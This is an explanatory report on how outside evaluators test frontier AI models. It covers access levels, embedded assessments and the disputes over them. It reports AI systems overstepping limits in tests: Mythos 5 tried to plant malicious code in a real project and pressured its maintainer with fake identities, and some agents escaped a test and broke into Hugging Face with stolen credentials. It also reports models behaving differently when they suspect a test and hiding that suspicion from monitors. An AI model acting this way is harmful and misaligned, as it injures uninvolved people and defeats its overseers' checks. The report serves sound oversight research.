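Both problems came up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), which put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often they tried to deliver malicious code to people uninvolved in the challenge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer.

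GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might therefore act differently on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way. Later Claude models attacked in at most 1% of runs, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from better recognition of the test.

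Evaluators mainly check whether a model is aware of being tested by reading its reasoning traces, and this check is getting weaker. In a Transluce study, models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an employee of an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that newer ones no longer do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also finds that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

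METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. A future model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since the model might have learned to hide them. If METR is right, outside tests that find no problems will not be enough on their own to show that a model is safe.

### Why results may not carry over to real use

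Even a valid score measures performance only under the test conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that statistical predictions from a score hold only for tasks drawn from the same set. A model that solves 60% of one collection of hacking problems should solve about 60% of further problems of that kind, but the score is little help in predicting whether the model could break into a bank's network.

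METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that tend to make the model look better. They are self-contained, the instructions are clear and a program can usually check the result. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. The people METR timed for comparison were also new to each task. An 8-hour time horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by someone who knows the project. METR expects time horizons in different fields to vary by several orders of magnitude.

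Zero Energy had some limitations that could overstate the models' abilities and others that could understate them. The range had automated protection but no security staff to notice an attack and respond, and it was much smaller and tidier than most companies' networks, so real attacks could be harder. But AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the models' results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

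Widening a test to make it more realistic brings its own difficulty. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variance. Suppose that randomness in the model makes its score vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Unreliable tools contribute 4 points and the behavior of other agents contributes 12. If these sources are independent, their variances add, so

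total standard deviation = √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13 points

The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of this figure, so evaluators would need about 19 times as many runs as for the model alone (13² / 3² ≈ 19). Each run would probably cost more, too.

### Tests that reached real people

Järviniemi and colleagues built their simulated challenges in response to an incident in AISI's own testing. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

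In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

Several test conditions made this possible. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Both were common practice. The instructions named the networks the models could attack but did not cover use of the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The behavior began on July 25, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers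 on July 28, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

These conditions do not fully explain what happened, because Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had the correct instructions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In their own replays with simulated tools, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 hints or statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

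During the original incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, often for reasons that did not support that conclusion. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when a model says its surroundings are fake.

The incident also meant that the runs were not fully independent, although the usual formulas for uncertainty assume they are. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left behind.

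OpenAI's disclosure of August 4, 2026, covered the AISI incident and another at Irregular, a security firm. Irregular had meant to keep its tests offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one test, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test, and used login details it found there. As of that disclosure, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

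Such incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and on July 30 reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January.

### Containment

AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so the remedy is stricter decisions about access. Irregular's tests were online by mistake, which calls for checks that the isolation works.

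AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened its network controls, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluations could resume. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. AISI also promised to check that each task can be solved by the intended route, which should improve the measurements too. It also reviewed old tests, scanning around 40,000 transcripts according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

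Irregular paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards to its test environment. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping rules. For its own training of frontier models, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a ban on live internet access and regular exercises in which strong models try to escape.

In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for testers that recommends giving agents few permissions, using credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The replays of the AISI incident support that warning, since an explicit instruction did not always stop Mythos 5.

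Containment can make a test less accurate. A model without internet access may do worse than a real attacker's model would, and a simulated internet gives the model more chances to notice that something is fake. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They are now trying to make their simulations more realistic.

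## How much access does an evaluator need?

Many of the checks described so far depend on what the developer lets outsiders see. Evaluators who have only the public product cannot search a model's unedited reasoning for signs that it recognized a test, or use a helpful-only version to repeat questions the model refused.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It describes the first part using terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings or the ability to train it further. White-box access means full access to the model's internal calculations.

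Terms such as "grey-box" are not yet standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean having the logs, prompts and tool records but no view inside the model. A report should therefore list what the evaluators could actually do.

### Three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into Access Levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

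| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | queries before release, helpful-only version, checkpoints (copies saved during training), reasoning traces, filters on or off | fine-tuning on the evaluators' data, sampling settings, output probabilities, filter responses | activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward a custom objective, direct tests of the filters |
| Information | system prompt and tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results, design and performance of safeguards | tool configurations, detailed internal test methods | breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
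| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |
| Might suit | a minor update or low-risk model | a large jump in ability | a release decision that depends on the result |

The researchers matched the levels to their reading of the European Union's Code of Practice, under which they consider AL1 the minimum. They think developers could offer AL2 now, having already provided most of its parts at one time or another. AL3 is more experimental. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights are not public).

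AL1 is stricter than common practice, mainly because of its 20-business-day requirement. The Access Levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give.

### What each kind of access reveals

Testing through the **public interface** shows what an ordinary user can get from the product. Its filters and standing instructions are in place, so evaluators will not raise a false alarm about an ability that these block.

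With a **helpful-only model**, a version that doesn't refuse requests, evaluators can test whether a capability exists without mistaking a refusal for inability. If they can also switch the filters off separately, they can tell which layer of protection stopped a request.

**Reasoning traces** can show whether a model lacked the knowledge or held back, and whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test. Editing the traces can show how much that suspicion affects its behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions, or hidden misbehavior, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators who could only count covert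 actions would have recorded the 13.2% rate without knowing that it depended partly on the model's suspicion.

**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model a little further on new examples. It can show whether safety training has removed an ability or only hidden it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Fine-tuning is most relevant when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights. A higher score after fine-tuning may also mean that the examples taught the model something new, so they shouldn't contain test answers.

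Grey-box access can include the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which helps when a dangerous answer is rare. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer 2% of the time. Evaluators who ask 50 times have a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.98⁵⁰) and may conclude that the model doesn't know it. With the probabilities, they can read the 2% from a single query. Having the probabilities saves fewer queries when the answer is long or follows a lot of reasoning.

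**Weights and activations** let evaluators examine how a model works internally. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it works on an answer, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find patterns in them. This can keep evaluators from wrongly concluding that a model is safe when it suspects it is being tested but does not write that down. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview stated such a suspicion 0.8% of the time, while methods that read its activations found an unstated one 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the related patterns, some kinds of misbehavior increased. Evaluators with access to the weights can also compute gradients, which show how to change an input to make a failure more likely. This lets them find some attacks much faster than by trial and error.

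Probes can be wrong, and Anthropic ran these tests itself. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same tools as a company's internal testers, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need them.

**Training records** show what a model could have learned and what its training rewarded. Evaluators can use them to avoid mistaking memorized answers for ability. They can also use them to judge whether clean reasoning traces are reliable evidence, since a developer might have trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of them. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, it relied on OpenAI's statements, without verifying them, that the company had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Detailed training records would have allowed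 METR to check at least part of these statements.

**Staff interviews** can reveal whether people follow the company's stated procedures and whether there have been problems that the documents leave out. Without interviews, evaluators might take a model's good behavior as proof that the company is well run. Written questions can provide some of the same information. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft internal review. But a company can agree on the wording of a written answer, while an interviewer can ask follow-up questions and compare what different people say.

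### One claim at each level

Evaluators might test the claim that a model cannot help a novice grow a dangerous virus. In this example, they have 200 laboratory questions and decide beforehand that a score below 20% would support the claim. The following figures are invented, and the test results are reassuring at every level of access.

Evaluators who can use only the public product find that the model refuses 180 of 200 questions and answers 10 of the other 20 correctly. They can conclude that a novice who asks directly gets very little help, but the model itself might be able to answer anywhere from 5% to 95% of the questions.

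At AL1, a helpful-only version attempts all 200 questions and gets 24 right, or 12%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. In its reasoning traces, the errors look like honest mistakes. The evaluators can now say that the model does poorly even without refusals, at least with the prompts and tools they tried. The model could still have an ability that its training suppressed or that it is hiding.

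At AL2, the evaluators fine-tune the model on ordinary laboratory procedures, and the score rises only to 15%. The small rise makes a hidden ability less likely, and it also suggests that a customer who did similar fine-tuning would not get a dangerous assistant.

At AL3, probes find no sign that the model recognized the test or knew the answers to the questions it got wrong. The training records show that the developer removed most papers on the subject from the training data. The evaluators have an explanation for the low score, and so more reason to expect similar results on questions they did not ask.

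An interview could still overturn all this if, for example, an engineer mentioned that a colleague had reached 35% last week with a better harness but had not yet written it up. Even without such a result, the questions are only a proxy for an uplift trial.

Disproving the claim takes much less access. If the public product correctly guides a novice through the whole procedure, the claim is false, and an evaluator can show this without seeing the weights.

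### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues similarly argued in January 2024 that black-box tests can show that a problem exists, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that there isn't one. There are too many possible inputs, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. With black-box access, they also can't study a model separately from its filters, and a model's explanations of its own decisions are often unfaithful. A system may also pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. As far as the public knew at the time, outside evaluators of leading closed models got black-box access and limited documentation.

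Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil's audits use historical data on how a system treated real people, so the auditor doesn't have to guess at inputs. In O'Neil's view, an auditor's job is to find out whether something is going wrong, not why. An auditor also paid to fix faults would have a reason to find them.

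This is a good argument for systems that have already made many decisions about people, such as patients. But an unreleased model has no such history, and some of the harms are too serious to wait for. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the more moderate position that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system.

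Access has generally improved since then. The less restricted versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI shared in 2025 included a helpful-only or base model with no filters, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have shared details of their safeguards with UK AISI and CAISI, including the scores their filters assign. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and a wide range of non-public information. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

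Companies can also withdraw access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test a new Claude model before its release in September 2026. AISI could still find problems later, but not in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

Evaluators can study an open-weight model's weights for as long as they like, but without the company's help they can't see its internal records or interview its staff. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without the companies' involvement.

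### How long evaluators get

The Code of Practice treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most tests. Evaluators usually get less. These examples come from miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
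| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
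| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list may not be representative, because many companies and evaluators don't disclose the time. Also, an AI model did the initial research, and a person then spot-checked it.

According to TechBriefly (2025), testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some worrying abilities only after two months. Evaluators now have more ready-made tests and may work faster, but Charnock and colleagues found that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

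A longer evaluation may force the developer to delay a release. The model can also change so much in four weeks that the results no longer apply to the released version. METR's Frontier Risk Report avoided these problems by assessing the models that companies were using internally between February 16 and March 16, with no release date to meet.

Deeper access can save some time, since output probabilities give precise estimates from fewer runs. But extra documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them. The underlying problem may be that access is voluntary. One evaluator said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that voluntary access forces evaluators to stay on the companies' "good side" and leads to short windows and limited access.

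### Companies' objections, and what the answers cost

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and should first show that they can protect it. Companies have good reasons to be careful. Output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of the weights. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a real attack. People who test for several companies may accidentally pass on trade secrets. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

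Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. Several measures can reduce the risks, but most make the evaluator's work harder.

With a **research interface**, the weights stay on the company's servers and evaluators send in the analyses they want to run. They can do only what the interface supports, and the company may see their private questions. In one version, evaluators develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. If a fault in a test appears only with the real model, they have to fix it and resubmit the test.

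**Secure computing environments** can stop the company from reading the evaluators' questions and the evaluators from copying the model. One example is a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps data hidden even from the computer's operator. But Charnock and colleagues think these tools still need to become more efficient for large models. Enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

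**On-site rooms** allow the most flexible work with the weights. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors for it. But evaluators have to travel, and they may not be able to use their own computers or consult colleagues. Small teams and those based far away would find this hardest.

Company devices with temporary accounts make it harder to copy files, and they log what evaluators open. The company can see from the log what evaluators are investigating, which is awkward if the subject is its own conduct. Evaluators may also have to work without their usual software.

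With **restricted teams**, only a few auditors see the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to them on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarize it. The other auditors can't fully check their colleagues' judgment, and a summary may omit an important detail.

A company can save staff time by appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and by using standard terms instead of negotiating each time. But that person may become a bottleneck between the evaluators and the engineers who can answer their questions.

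Nondisclosure agreements can also limit what evaluators publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR got better terms for the Frontier Risk Report, which the participating companies had no right to veto. Each company could still remove its own non-public information, or leave the project silently before approving any of that information for publication.

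## What happens when evaluators work inside the company?

Most outside evaluators have worked at a distance. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the company, usually in its offices, where they can use internal systems, read records and talk to staff. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) say evaluators should have the same access as an employee who does similar risk work.

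Their main argument is that some risks exist only inside the company. Developers use their strongest models as agents that write code, run experiments and check other models, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public versions. Whether this is safe depends on the agents' permissions, who monitors them and how staff respond to alarms. A company could build a copy of these systems for remote testing, but the real ones change constantly, and evaluators would struggle to tell whether the copy was accurate.

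Working on site also improves security, because evaluators don't need login details that a thief could steal from their own network. If an incident happens, they will already know the systems and have signed the contracts. However, the company has less control over what they learn, and they may overhear things unrelated to the assessment.

### Models from other industries

Several American industries have resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. A meat plant can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there.

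These industries also have rules for problems that worry AI companies. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank gives the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, so they have less reason to go easy on a possible employer. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites without warning, but governments have to approve each inspector and may send someone to accompany them.

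The comparison with banking is limited because American bank examiners get their powers from the law, so a bank can't send them home or negotiate what they may read. Evaluators work inside an AI company only because the company agreed to have them, so nearly everything about their work depends on the contract.

### What the contract has to settle

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models are aligned during training and in use. Evaluators would test live systems, interview staff and read internal records, then compare the results. For example, they might find that an engineer's account of how quickly staff respond to alarms doesn't match the incident log.

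Evaluators also have to agree with the company on how long to stay. A fixed period is easy to plan but can end just as the evaluators find something. A flexible one lets them finish, though it needs a rule for when to stop. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because findings about fast-changing systems soon go out of date. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticize them, so colleagues who work elsewhere should review the findings from time to time. A continuous presence also takes many qualified people, and few organizations have enough.

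Companies also worry that a court could demand an evaluator's records. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to let evaluators in.

Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they are unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication. This might persuade more companies to take part, but if a company used the clause, the public would learn only that an assessment had happened.

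The proposal also makes one senior employee responsible for acting on the findings and sends serious or unresolved concerns to the board. Evaluators would eventually be able to take the worst cases to a government body, though companies may not agree to this voluntarily.

### The first assessments, March to August 2026

METR did the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. METR's public report describes no procedure for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix them.

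A similar pilot ran at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They were accompanied by OpenAI employees and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

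OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what was redacted. The evaluators had agreed to these terms. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. The pilot is better evidence that outsiders can do useful work inside OpenAI than that the public will hear about the results.

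METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face incident that summer. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The return visits let them ask for fuller records after they found gaps in the first set.

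The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used. Reading the message board alone, at one entry every five seconds for eight hours a day, would take one person more than 200 working days. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, who wrote that the output of the agents doing the analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

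The investigators also had limited access. They could not query the main model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The report, published in late August, explained how significant the redactions were, which made it more open than the summary of the monitoring pilot, and readers could at least see where the evidence was thin.

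### The September pledges

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. The first step he proposed was embedded evaluators, because outsiders would have to verify any slowdown. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", regardless of what other companies did. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process.

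According to Charnock and colleagues, the pledge would give evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact several kinds of sensitive material, such as trade secrets and legally privileged documents, but could not redact findings just because it disliked them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support, but Nadella warned against leaving oversight to a few organizations.

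### Anthropic chooses Accenture

Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

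Accenture was already a close business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation, an arrangement it describes as temporary.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: no frontier company should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. Charnock and colleagues, who cite similar conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, add that evaluators should control the text of their own reports.

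Accenture does not seem to meet the condition about other business. It earns money from a product that a critical report could damage, so it would have a conflict of interest even if Anthropic never applied any pressure. Anthropic chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge could help with some tests of safeguards, but it is less relevant to checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

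According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic said that it would announce other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers. Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would fund its own work. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

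### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to protect open discussion between its own safety researchers and external ones.

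OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that it supplied no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had complained on an exit call that Balesni talked too much to outside safety organizations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets and denied leaking any. All three researchers believed they were fired because of their work on safety.

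After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company also said there was a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing the contracts.

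OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, embedded assessment depends on frank conversations with staff, and employees may say less after colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about such conversations, particularly if they don't know which rule those colleagues broke. The three researchers warned that this was already happening.

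### The four agreements of November 16

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said they also supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

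The table draws on OpenAI's announcement and on the terms that the assessors and reporters have described.

| Assessor | Scope | Length | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | four months, with a team of six | agreed models and checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning traces, approved staff | two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavorable |
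| METR | misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | not given | checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records for that run | not given |
| Transluce | quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | no public results about internal-only models |
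| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | not given | "deep access" to internal models and systems | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication along the way |

**Apollo's** public terms are the most detailed. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that models don't do this even in tough tests, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because it looks bad.

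Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a log, before reporting it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumors, but it may also keep a true and important remark from ever being published.

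**METR** will study a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

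Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI runs on its models, but it can't publish what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An embedded assessor matters most for those models, because the public can't test them.

Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an assessment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

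### Do the agreements meet the pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that OpenAI's four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to accept OpenAI's involvement.

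Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, argued that an investigation isn't independent when its subject has the final say on so much of it. The three dismissed researchers also considered the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. In the week of the dismissals, Balesni watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni wrote that nobody had a good answer.

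OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right about the pledge. OpenAI's researchers can talk to colleagues without asking permission, but none of the four assessors can do so freely. The arrangements are also temporary pilots, as Zvi points out, and none includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was central to Amodei's proposal, which Altman had said OpenAI would match.

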